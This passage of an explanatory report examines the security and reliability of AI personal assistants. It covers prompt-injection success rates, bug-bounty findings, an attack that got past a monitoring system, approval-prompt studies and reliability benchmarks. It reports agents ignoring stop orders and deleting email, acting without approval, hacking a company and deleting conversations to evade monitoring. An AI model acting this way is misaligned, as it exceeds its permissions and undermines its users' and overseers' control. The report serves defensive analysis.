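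Attackers who learn from each failure can succeed far more often than the formula predicts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fixed emails worked in one scenario out of 150. At that rate, the formula gives a 26% chance of success over 45 attempts, but their adaptive attacker, which had up to 45 attempts per scenario, succeeded 96.7% of the time. The formula assumes that the forty-fifth email is no more likely to work than the first, which is reasonable for a criminal who reuses old tricks but not for one who can see the assistant's replies.

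How much criminals can see of their attacks' results depends on the product. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn what it did with the message, but one who installs the same assistant on their own account can test attacks on it repeatedly and see the results until the company notices.

### One email to ten million people

A criminal who doesn't care whose data they get can target many people. If a hostile email works 0.1% of the time, sending one to each of 10 million users would compromise about 10,000 of them. Muse alone has 10 million accounts, though not all of them will have an inbox connected.

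The 10,000 is an average, and the actual number could be far from it because everyone has the same assistant. Suppose the 0.1% comes from one wording in 1,000 that works on every copy, while the other 999 work on none. A criminal who picked a wording at random would compromise everybody one time in 1,000 and nobody otherwise. A criminal who tested wordings first could find the one that works.

A large campaign is also easier to spot than a single email. If the email provider or the assistant's maker blocked the message after 100,000 deliveries, the 0.1% rate would produce about 100 victims instead of 10,000. The speed of their response can therefore matter as much as the model's resistance, and none of the benchmarks measures that speed.

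The defenders' expected-value test uses an individual's yearly probability of a successful attack, which depends partly on the success rate per attempt. Suppose someone receives ten well-made hostile emails a year and each has a 0.2% chance of working, which is Opus 5's rate for a single attempt. The chance that at least one works is about 2%. In the earlier example of an assistant worth $600 a year, that is well below the 12% break-even point for a $5,000 loss but above the 1.2% break-even point for a $50,000 loss. With two such emails a year, the chance would be 0.4%, below both break-even points.

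The benchmarks can't show whether two or ten is closer to the truth, because that depends on how many criminals write to assistants. A successful attack also doesn't always cause a loss, since the software around the model may block the payment or the thief may find nothing worth stealing.

### What researchers have found in Muse

Outside researchers have examined Muse more publicly than its rivals, partly because Meta pays them to. On 2 November, Meta disclosed that it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. eWEEK describes five of the findings. Security researchers have published others, most of which are ordinary software faults that would be dangerous even if nobody could fool the model.

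| Problem | What went wrong | Did the attacker have to fool the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A web page got Muse to take actions its safeguards should have blocked | The page imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool | Yes |
| Conversations and access tokens were exposed on test machines | A login check trusted outside requests after a system migration | No |
| One-time passcodes in email became readable | Specially formatted text got past a filter | No |
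| A malicious Android app could obtain credentials | Muse's app could load a hostile page with special privileges | No |
| An attacker already on a Mac could run code as Muse | The automatic update mechanism was open to abuse | No |
| Outsiders could find shared conversations | Their web addresses were listed publicly | No |

Meta paid $90,000 for the attack in the first row and says its detection software now recognises the original trick and 100 variations. eWEEK notes that nobody independent has confirmed this, and that Meta hasn't said how often the software wrongly flags harmless pages. An attack can also be reworded in far more than 100 ways.

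The passcode fault, which also earned $90,000, undermined Meta's promise that Muse ignores one-time codes in a connected inbox. Meta has since fixed it.

The largest reward, $300,000, went to the researcher who got into the Meta staff's test machines about four months before Muse launched. Meta shut the service down. Meta chose which five findings to describe, so they can't show what proportion of the 64 involved a manipulated model.

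Another fault can't be classified because Reuters' account of it doesn't specify whether the attacker would have had to fool the model or exploit a bug. The article, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, relays a report of 25 September that an outside researcher had found a way to reach a user's cloud computer, including emails and files. Meta first rated the fault SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, and added a clearer safety warning to Muse.

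TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* describes a different attack, which security researcher Patrick Wardle found in September. An attacker who had already broken into a user's Mac could intercept Muse's voice dictation, take the token that came with it and give the assistant orders. The attack doesn't depend on an error by the model, since the orders appear to come from its user. Someone with that much control of a computer could steal a lot anyway, but as Wardle explained, with the assistant they don't have to write software to do it.

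The most serious published attack came in November from the security company NebuSec. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a single malicious web page was enough to start the attack on Muse. According to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, once Muse opened the page during a task, the page could alter the user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server, without triggering a request for approval. NebuSec then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux operating system and took complete control of the user's cloud computer.

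From there, the researchers reached the stored login details and the Sentinel, the separate system meant to check everything Muse sends out. Sheasha had written that an attacker who controlled the agent's part of the computer would not automatically control the part that holds the security software. That was accurate, because NebuSec needed extra flaws to cross that boundary, but it did cross it. NebuSec did not get into other users' machines or the server that hosts them, and it says Meta's developers fixed the flaws before it published.

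Attack success rates would miss this attack because it consisted mostly of software faults. A model that resisted every planted instruction could still have opened the page. The attack is also a problem for people who would rely on containment, since barriers outside the model are software and have bugs too. But engineers can usually find and remove the exact bug, while a model that has learned to resist one false message may still fail against the next.

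### Attacks by criminals

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from researchers and companies. The most prominent reports of real attackers concern a customer support assistant rather than a personal one. Hackers allegedly used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, according to reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit. The claims coincided with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, a senior US Space Force official and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. In March, Meta had promoted the support assistant as a way to prevent account takeovers. Meta seems to have fixed the vulnerability since, although the evidence for this is hackers' messages to each other on Telegram.

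The support assistant works for Meta, not for an individual user, so its victims may never have given an AI access to anything. The case is still relevant because it suggests that criminals will target an AI system once it has power over accounts worth stealing.

None of the accounts of Muse's flaws identifies a consumer who lost money or data to a criminal. eWEEK notes that Meta's disclosure confirms access to test machines but not to real customers' machines. Fadilpašić reports no known abuse of NebuSec's flaws.

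Outsiders have seen real users' private information in one case, which involved no manipulation. According to Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, researchers at the security firm Claroc found links to 6,800 conversations that Muse users had chosen to share. Muse built each web address from the conversation's title, and the addresses appeared in public records, so anyone could look them up. The conversations included a small-business loan application and a bank's fraud alert with partial account details. Users presumably had not meant to share them with everyone. Meta suspended the feature. It is unknown whether anyone malicious found the links before Claroc did.

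The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A manipulated assistant can forward a message without its user noticing, the attackers won't publicise it, and the stolen details may not be used for fraud until months later. By then it looks like any other fraud, and the victim will probably report it to a bank, which has no reason to ask about an AI assistant.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that criminals rarely rob people through their assistants. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that such thefts are widespread and that they are rare. If they were widespread, there might be a 50% chance that a confirmed case would have come out by now. If they were rare, the chance would be perhaps 5%. Hearing of no cases should then raise the person's confidence that thefts are rare from 50% to about 66%. If even widespread theft had only a 10%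 chance of coming to light this early, that confidence would rise only to about 51%.

The companies can find out much more easily, because they can check what each assistant read and where it sent data. Meta could search its records for signs that someone had used NebuSec's flaws before the fix. According to Elbalad, Meta has not publicly confirmed the fix or said whether an attacker reached any user's data.

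## Whether asking the user for approval prevents harm

All three views rely partly on the user's approval. Schneier and Raghavan criticise assistants for not stopping to ask the user, Franco defends his assistants partly because he watches what they do, and Meta's Rule of Two accepts a person's approval as the safeguard when an agent has all three dangerous properties.

An approval prompt is a request that the user confirm an action before the assistant takes it. It can't prevent harm if it never appears, and NebuSec's attack on Muse copied private conversations without triggering one. Muruaga warned that telling an assistant to ask may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway,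 and didn't stop when she told it to. Even when software outside the model makes the assistant wait for approval, the user may approve something harmful.

### When assistants ask

Suppose the assistant on the subscription errand finds 12 subscriptions to cancel. If it asks before every action, it would need approval to search the inbox, open each website and sign in, which could mean 40 or 50 prompts. If it asks only before risky actions, it would ask 12 times, once per cancellation.

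The user could also set rules in advance, such as "never delete files" or "always ask before spending money", or a second model could review each action and decide which ones need a person's approval. Ideally, the second model would flag only the storage plan that holds the family photographs, but it would need information about what the plan was for. Muse and dots both use a separate check of this general kind alongside their prompts.

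Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop assistant), Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The commercial products tended to either ask users for approval constantly or leave the decision to a model that users could barely see or control.

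ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, did not let users set permissions for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Claude once created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

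Twelve of the proposed systems reduced the work of setting permissions, 12 enforced the rules predictably, and 11 based them on formal definitions, but none fully did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though most of the commercial products did.

Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, before Muse and dots existed, and ChatGPT's permission settings have changed since. They also couldn't see inside the products, so they inferred how approval worked from what the products did.

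### What a 93% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Anthropic noticed this effect, called approval fatigue, within weeks of launch.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. Most of the requests may have been sound, and a careful user would have approved those.

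How much harm approval requests prevent depends on the share of harmful requests that users refuse, which their overall approval rate doesn't measure. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and each approves 930. The first reads every request and refuses all 10 harmful ones along with 60 others. The second refuses 70 at random and on average stops fewer than one harmful request. The share of sound requests that users approve also matters, since someone who refused everything would stop every harmful request but get nothing done.

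Other evidence does suggest that people tire of prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Anthropic was promoting a replacement for the prompts, so it had a reason to stress their failings.

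Turning off approval prompts isn't always careless. Experienced Claude Code users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

It can also be impossible for users to judge an action from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that users' review of actions was a factor in 105. In 80 of the 105, users had approved everything automatically. In 31 of the 105, the prompt gave users too little information, often because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to their files.

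All of this evidence comes from programming, where users can often read the commands. Anthropic says that a non-technical worker shouldn't be expected to judge them, and prefers fixed limits for such users. Requests from a personal assistant may be easier to understand, since most people can tell what "send this email to Anna" means. But few people would know what they were agreeing to if an assistant asked for wider access to an account.

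### Measuring how many harmful requests people refuse

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

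The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
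| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. They did best with a prompt that described in a sentence or two what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor. But each group had only 20 people, and the adjusted difference between the short description and the full log could be anything from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When harm built up over several steps, the two did equally badly, with people approving 7 of 30 requests in each case.

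These refusal rates can go into the defenders' expected-value test. In the earlier example, ten well-made hostile emails a year gave a 2% chance of a successful attack, which was too high to accept when the possible loss was $50,000. If every attack had to pass an approval prompt, the ordinary prompt would reduce that chance to 1.1% and the best one to about 0.5%. Both are below the 1.2% break-even point, though 1.1% is only slightly below it.

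Approving requests also takes time. If the assistant saves two hours a month, as in the example, seven prompts a day at 33 seconds per decision would use up nearly all of that time.

The refusal rates are probably also higher than they would be in real use. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, but a real user might approve hundreds of sound requests before seeing a harmful one. A manipulated assistant can ask more than once, too. If a user refuses each harmful request 76% of the time and the decisions are independent, the user has a 56% chance of approving at least one of three.

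### Requests that go beyond the task

Yan tested 113 Americans who didn't work in software, so they were more like the users of Muse or dots than software workers would be. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and calendar tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

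One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

When asked about the unrequested actions, the first group approved 40% of them, the second 46% and the third 67%. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would find helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rates were 32%, 40% and 61%. Reading private messages is harder to excuse, but 35% of the first group approved it.

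In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so it made no mistakes that mattered here. The protection failed afterward, when users approved flagged actions.

Rules set in advance did worst, largely because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 at a prompt. Yan can't explain why they approved so many. This group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so the comparison with the other groups isn't exact. The simulation also used no real money or accounts, which may have made participants in every group more relaxed.

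Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, although the third group stopped far fewer of the unrequested actions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising an agent on programming tasks and found that they were often highly confident while missing faults that weren't obvious from the agent's work. How safe users feel is therefore a poor guide to how well approval protects them.

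### People who aren't looking for trouble

In those experiments, the participants' main job was to judge the assistant. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people other tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or dealing with email, with help from an assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

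Only 8.6% of participants who saw a standard safety notice noticed the attack. The rate rose to 20% with a reminder that stayed on the screen, and to only 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others, and some of those who missed the attack trusted the assistant more because it had shown them a warning.

This measures whether people noticed something odd, not whether they would refuse a payment when asked about it directly. A real approval prompt probably works better than Li's warnings, because it asks for a decision, but worse than Hossain's best prompt, because the user is usually busy with something else. The gap between 25% and 76% is wide, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens after months of routine approvals.

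*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people using manipulative websites alone with people overseeing OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, on the same kinds of task. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

### Better prompts, and fewer of them

Clearer prompts have the best evidence among the possible remedies, from Hossain's experiment. A preview of the exact message or payment builds on the same idea, but it has to include the details that matter to the user's decision. A preview of Yeh's $200 dinner reservation would have needed to show the cancellation fee as well as the restaurant and time. In the invoice example, even a preview of the whole file would help only if the user remembered the original instruction, so Hossain and colleagues put that instruction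 on the screen. They also recommend checking again if the details change after approval, because otherwise the assistant could carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

Fewer prompts save users effort. Anthropic cut prompts by 84% in Claude Code by confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer, where it could work without asking. It is less clear that people judge the remaining prompts better. Yan's second group saw ten prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, although a session of about 11 minutes may have been too short for fatigue to affect their decisions.

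Software could also block some actions without asking the user. Claude Code's auto mode does this by having a model review actions, but according to Anthropic it still misses about 17% of actions that go further than the user wanted.

Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of gate, which tracks where data came from and compares each action with the user's instruction. Across two small language models, it cut successful attacks from 110 to 13 out of 240, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 214 to 206. When the researchers changed their attacks to get around the gate, successful attacks against one of the models rose from 6 to 12 out of 120. The gate also needs a clear instruction to enforce, such as "summary totals only", and people don't always give one. The researchers suggest letting the software block what it can identify and asking the user only when it lacks the evidence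 to decide.

A delay with an undo button would suit actions that are easy to reverse. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, but didn't test it. Because the action goes ahead unless the user cancels, a countdown offers little protection to someone who is asleep while the assistant works. For a message to a stranger, the delay would have to come before sending.

The experiments by Hossain, Yan and Li didn't test confirmation on a separate device, such as a phone that the assistant can't control. The case for it is strongest where the assistant could answer the prompt itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) found that outsiders could get browser assistants to accept consent screens on their users' behalf. A fingerprint check on the user's phone would show that a person had approved the request but not that they had read it, so the phone would still need to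 display the recipient, the amount and anything else that might change their decision.

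## How often assistants go wrong with no attacker involved

The safety researcher whose agent ignored the words "confirm before acting" was Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, working to make AI systems do what people intend. Willison (2026) reproduces her February 2026 posts and describes a screenshot of the conversation. Yue had connected OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to her real inbox and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started deleting her email anyway.

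At 6 p.m. Meta's safety director asked her OpenClaw agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac Mini it was running on and shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, which seems inconsistent with a command that spared recent messages.

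Yue worked out most of the cause herself. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears the limit, the software condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. Her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a practice inbox that was too small to trigger it. She blamed her own overconfidence and called it a "rookie mistake".

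Yue had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from OpenClaw's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain why three later orders to stop had no effect. OpenClaw later wrote that it had saved a rule about getting approval first and that the deletions wouldn't happen again, but a saved rule is still only text for the model to read. The deletions were possible because OpenClaw had permission to delete, but its job was to make suggestions, which required only permission to read.

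### Shane Mac's bank balances

Read-only permission didn't stop AI agents from exposing the finances of Shane Mac, chief executive of the startup XMTP Labs, to his colleagues. According to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, he had been using Grok Bot, an always-on agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, since August 2026. One of his agents, which he named "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts, and another, "Chief of Staff", was connected to Slack, his company's chat service. In the autumn an employee warned him that a team channel was showing his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance. The Austrian report *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, in Heute, says other executives could see the details for about two hours.

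Heute reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could talk to the agent that did. Because one agent had the title "CFO", the other apparently treated the executives' channel as the right place for the report. Mint emphasizes that the agent mixed up chat groups with similar names, and reports that Mac wrote it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He had also complained on X that nobody had prompted the post. Both statements could be true if he had asked for a regular summary without making clear where it should go.

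Each agent's permissions looked sensible separately, but the two agents could communicate, so together they could read Mac's finances and publish them. An accidental leak needs only two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, private data and a way to send it out, because no attacker has to get instructions in. Labels like those in Microsoft's FIDES, which record who may read each item, address this problem directly, since Mac's colleagues had no right to read his bank statement. SpaceXAI's team told Mac that it had fixed the fault.

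Assistants seem to commonly confuse people or things that share a name. Shalini Dinesh told Mint that Muse handled the invitations to her son's birthday party well but merged two children with the same first name into one guest. She caught the mistake because she checked the list. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended. The assistant may pick an email from the wrong Bob, or take the wrong dates from a long thread.

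Geambasu and colleagues think assistants fail this way because they improvise a new plan for every request. They propose having automated engineers design and test a procedure once for many users to share. In the Airbnb example, the email program could show a booking link beside Bob's message, so the user would choose the email by clicking. The software could still misread the dates, but the engineers could test for that.

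The proposal assumes that people's requests are similar enough to share procedures, which is still a hypothesis. It suits hotel bookings better than managing children's activities. Jesse Levey, a founder, gave up on having Muse manage his three children's activities because the details were scattered across team apps, group chats and calendars. When he asked Claude for a more powerful agent, it suggested hiring a person part-time.

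### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Yue and Mac had both used their assistants for weeks without trouble, so a few good results are weak evidence that the next one will be good. An assistant's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, and its consistency is whether it does the same thing each time it gets the same request.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents act as customer service staff, introduced pass^*k* to measure consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of succeeding on all *k* attempts at one task is *p*^*k*. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%.

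Two assistants with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten. Both score 90% on a single attempt. If a task counts as a success only when all eight attempts succeed, the first scores 43% and the second still scores 90%. The second is also easier to use, because its user can learn which ten tasks to do by hand.

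*One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) measured pass^20, the share of tasks a model completes on all 20 attempts, across 507 business tasks. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, succeeded 58.31% of the time on a single attempt and had a pass^20 of 46.89%. If Astra had a 58.31% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%, so it must succeed almost every time on roughly half the tasks and fail most of the time on the rest. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%.

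These figures slightly overstate reliability because they are estimated from each task's success rate. A task that failed once in 20 attempts still counts as about a third of a success. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, had a pass^20 of 11.75% but completed only 44 tasks, or 8.7%, on every attempt.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues are less optimistic about progress. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in a checked subset of τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA's 165 general research questions. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, even with the deliberate randomness in their output switched off where possible. The models became much more accurate over those two years, but an overall reliability score improved only a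 little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On the business tasks, Astra beat GPT-5.2 by 12 percentage points on a single attempt and by 35 points on pass^20, which suggests that consistency has started to catch up with single-attempt accuracy, at least for structured work like this.

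The study also examines how assistants cope with ordinary variation. Most models dealt well with technical trouble, such as a service that timed out, but many were more sensitive to wording. For example, a model might do better when asked to "cancel a subscription" than when asked to "end a plan". A user whose request succeeded may not know that the phrasing mattered.

The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was after every task. Recent models had become better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, the models had not become noticeably better at rating their successes above their failures, and some of the newest had become worse. A model that gets 70% of tasks right and reports 70% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which tasks to check.

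### Scores on everyday chores

Four tests published since June 2026 come closer to the work of a personal assistant. *MyPCBench* (2026) recreates a fictional person's whole computer, with tasks modelled on real requests to OpenClaw. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test, uses an invented office worker's mail, calendar, contacts and to-do list. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) compares phone assistants across different users. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes shopping, travel and research tasks on the live web.

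| Test | Tasks | Assistant | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MyPCBench*, June | 184 requests across 17 apps | Claude Opus 4.6, the best tested | 55.4% |
| Singh and colleagues, September | 206 email and calendar tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best tested | 33.5% |
| *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, October | Phone tasks set up for different users | Average of six agents | 50.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, November | 77 shopping, travel, research and other tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, joint best | 54.55% |

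In the November test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, each completed 49.35% of the tasks, so the best models of autumn 2026 fail about half of a set of everyday tasks. Huang and colleagues scored each part of an answer from 1 to 5, and a task passed only if the total reached 85% and no part scored below 3. When the strongest models lost marks, they lost a single point 72% of the time. Often the answer included a detail that the web page it cited didn't support. People also leave things out when they plan a trip, so these scores don't show that an assistant is worse than its user.

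Some of the shortcomings would be expensive, though. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out to holidaymakers, and asked for a quick look at the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the cabin would have to be legally eligible but didn't check whether local rules allow such rentals. The strongest models lost marks on about one part in six for missing something the user needed but hadn't asked for. In more than half of these cases, the model had come across the missing point while working but left it out of the answer or put it where the user would probably overlook it.

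In the Microsoft test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's requests to the mail and calendar software went through 99.7% of the time, yet it completed only a third of the tasks. A request can go through and still fetch the wrong messages or leave the task unfinished. The model completed eight of the nine tasks that involved filing messages into folders, but only two of the 12 that involved changing a calendar. Singh and colleagues tested older models, once each, and some tasks called for functions that the agents didn't have. Removing those tasks lowered the scores, to 28.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The models also did worst on the tasks that the researchers had labelled easiest, which suggests that the grading or the mix of tasks explains some of the failures.

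Assistants succeed less often when a task involves more apps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of all tasks on the simulated computer but only 36% of those that involved seven or more apps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. Such a system would complete 36% of 20-step tasks if it could not correct any mistakes, and more if it noticed mistakes and tried again.

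The phone agents completed 59.3% of tasks when the instructions were explicit and 40.7% when the user left something implied. Their average score ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% depending on whose phone it was, so an overall average can mislead someone whose circumstances are unusual, such as a parent who knows two children with the same name.

These scores don't directly predict how Muse or dots would perform, because the software around a model affects the result. Huang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in four agent programs, and it completed between 12.99% and 32.47% of the tasks, depending on the program.

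### One mistake in a hundred

Test designers choose tasks hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, whereas many of the tasks people give assistants are easy. Even if an assistant gets 99% of a user's tasks right, and the user gives it 20 a day, the chance of a day without a mistake is 0.99^20, or 82%, so about one day in five contains an error. Over a year, the assistant would make about 73 errors in 7,300 tasks.

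Annica Benning, a communications professional who uses Instinct, told Mint that it works perfectly 90% of the time. That is her impression rather than a measured rate, but at 20 tasks a day it would mean two errors a day, or 730 a year.

Most of the 73 errors may not matter much. If the assistant saves three minutes on each task it gets right, and each mistake takes 20 minutes to fix, the user gains about 361 hours a year and loses 24. Finding the mistakes would take longer than fixing them, since one minute of checking per task adds up to another 122 hours. A user who doesn't check won't learn that a guest is missing from the list until the child turns up.

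The serious errors are those that cost real money, expose something private or can't be undone. If one error in ten is serious, the user faces about seven a year, and if one in 100 is, about one every 16 months. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the newest models committed far fewer of them. But the tests covered only 26 airline tasks, and a language model judged the severity, so the results can't settle which proportion is closer to the truth for someone's inbox and bank account.

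Errors may also cluster. Yue's assistant worked for weeks on her small practice inbox, then made hundreds of mistakes in one session on the real one. The figure of 73 errors a year is based on the assumption that each mistake affects one task, which doesn't hold for an assistant that can repeat an action in a loop.

### Doing more than the user asked

By Benning's account, Instinct has overreached at least twice. She had returned a swimsuit and asked it to show her some alternatives. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice, and she says she never approved it, but Instinct soon ordered a bikini anyway. She thinks this happened because Instinct requires approval for credit card payments, and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the fault was in ordinary software, which should have required approval for the purchase however it was paid for. Instinct also booked her a restaurant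 table for an evening when she already had plans, even though it had information about them. The restaurant waived the no-show fee of $50 a head.

In other cases the model's own behaviour is the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, a safety executive said it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, launched the dots agent on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. He played down the delay, saying the withheld model was "a little bit worse" on a few tests.

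The decision shows that OpenAI tests for overreach and will hold back a model that does badly, so the weakness didn't reach consumers. It also shows that a newer model can overreach more than an older one. If Altman meant that the withheld model was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, then the model that runs dots may meet OpenAI's standard by only a small margin. OpenAI's testers had found before the launch that dots didn't always ask for confirmation when they should.

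OpenAI has also disclosed that some of its agents went onto websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The information was public, so the concern is more that the agents went there than what they read. In a much more serious incident over the summer, OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Madison Mills, a reporter at Axios, told CBS News that Anthropic and OpenAI could be investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, including agents that deleted conversations so that people couldn't monitor them. Her figure is tentative and covers incidents of very different severity.

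Such incidents are poor evidence of how often a consumer's assistant will overstep, because the companies' internal agents do different work and don't necessarily stop for a user's approval. But the incidents do show that a capable model sometimes pursues a task past the limits its makers set, and nobody has shown that models stop doing this when the task is booking a holiday. A consumer assistant can also do harm more easily. The agents that hacked Hugging Face first had to gain internet access, whereas a dot starts with a browser and whatever accounts its user has connected.

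## Who bears the loss when an assistant does harm

If the restaurant had not waived Annica Benning's no-show fee, she would have had to pay for Instinct's mistake or persuade someone else to. Who pays affects whether an assistant is ready for account access, partly because a refund reduces what the user stands to lose. Someone who could lose $5,000 but can count on getting back all but $50 risks only $50 and the trouble of making a claim.

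Who pays also affects how much the provider gains by making the assistant more reliable. Suppose an assistant does 120 errands a year for each user and wrongly spends $900 on one errand in 1,000. The average loss is $108 per user per year. Repaying that would take nearly half of a $240 annual subscription, so the provider would have good reason not to let the assistant spend money until it improved. At one failure in 10,000 errands, the average loss would be only $10.80. If users bear the losses, this improvement saves the provider nothing directly, though it may still worry about its reputation.

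### A $25 limit and a $900 charge

CBS News gives "Don't spend more than $25" as an example of an instruction that a planted message could make an assistant ignore. If a user sets that limit for a birthday present and a hostile web page leads the assistant to spend $900, who bears the loss in the United States depends largely on the payment method.

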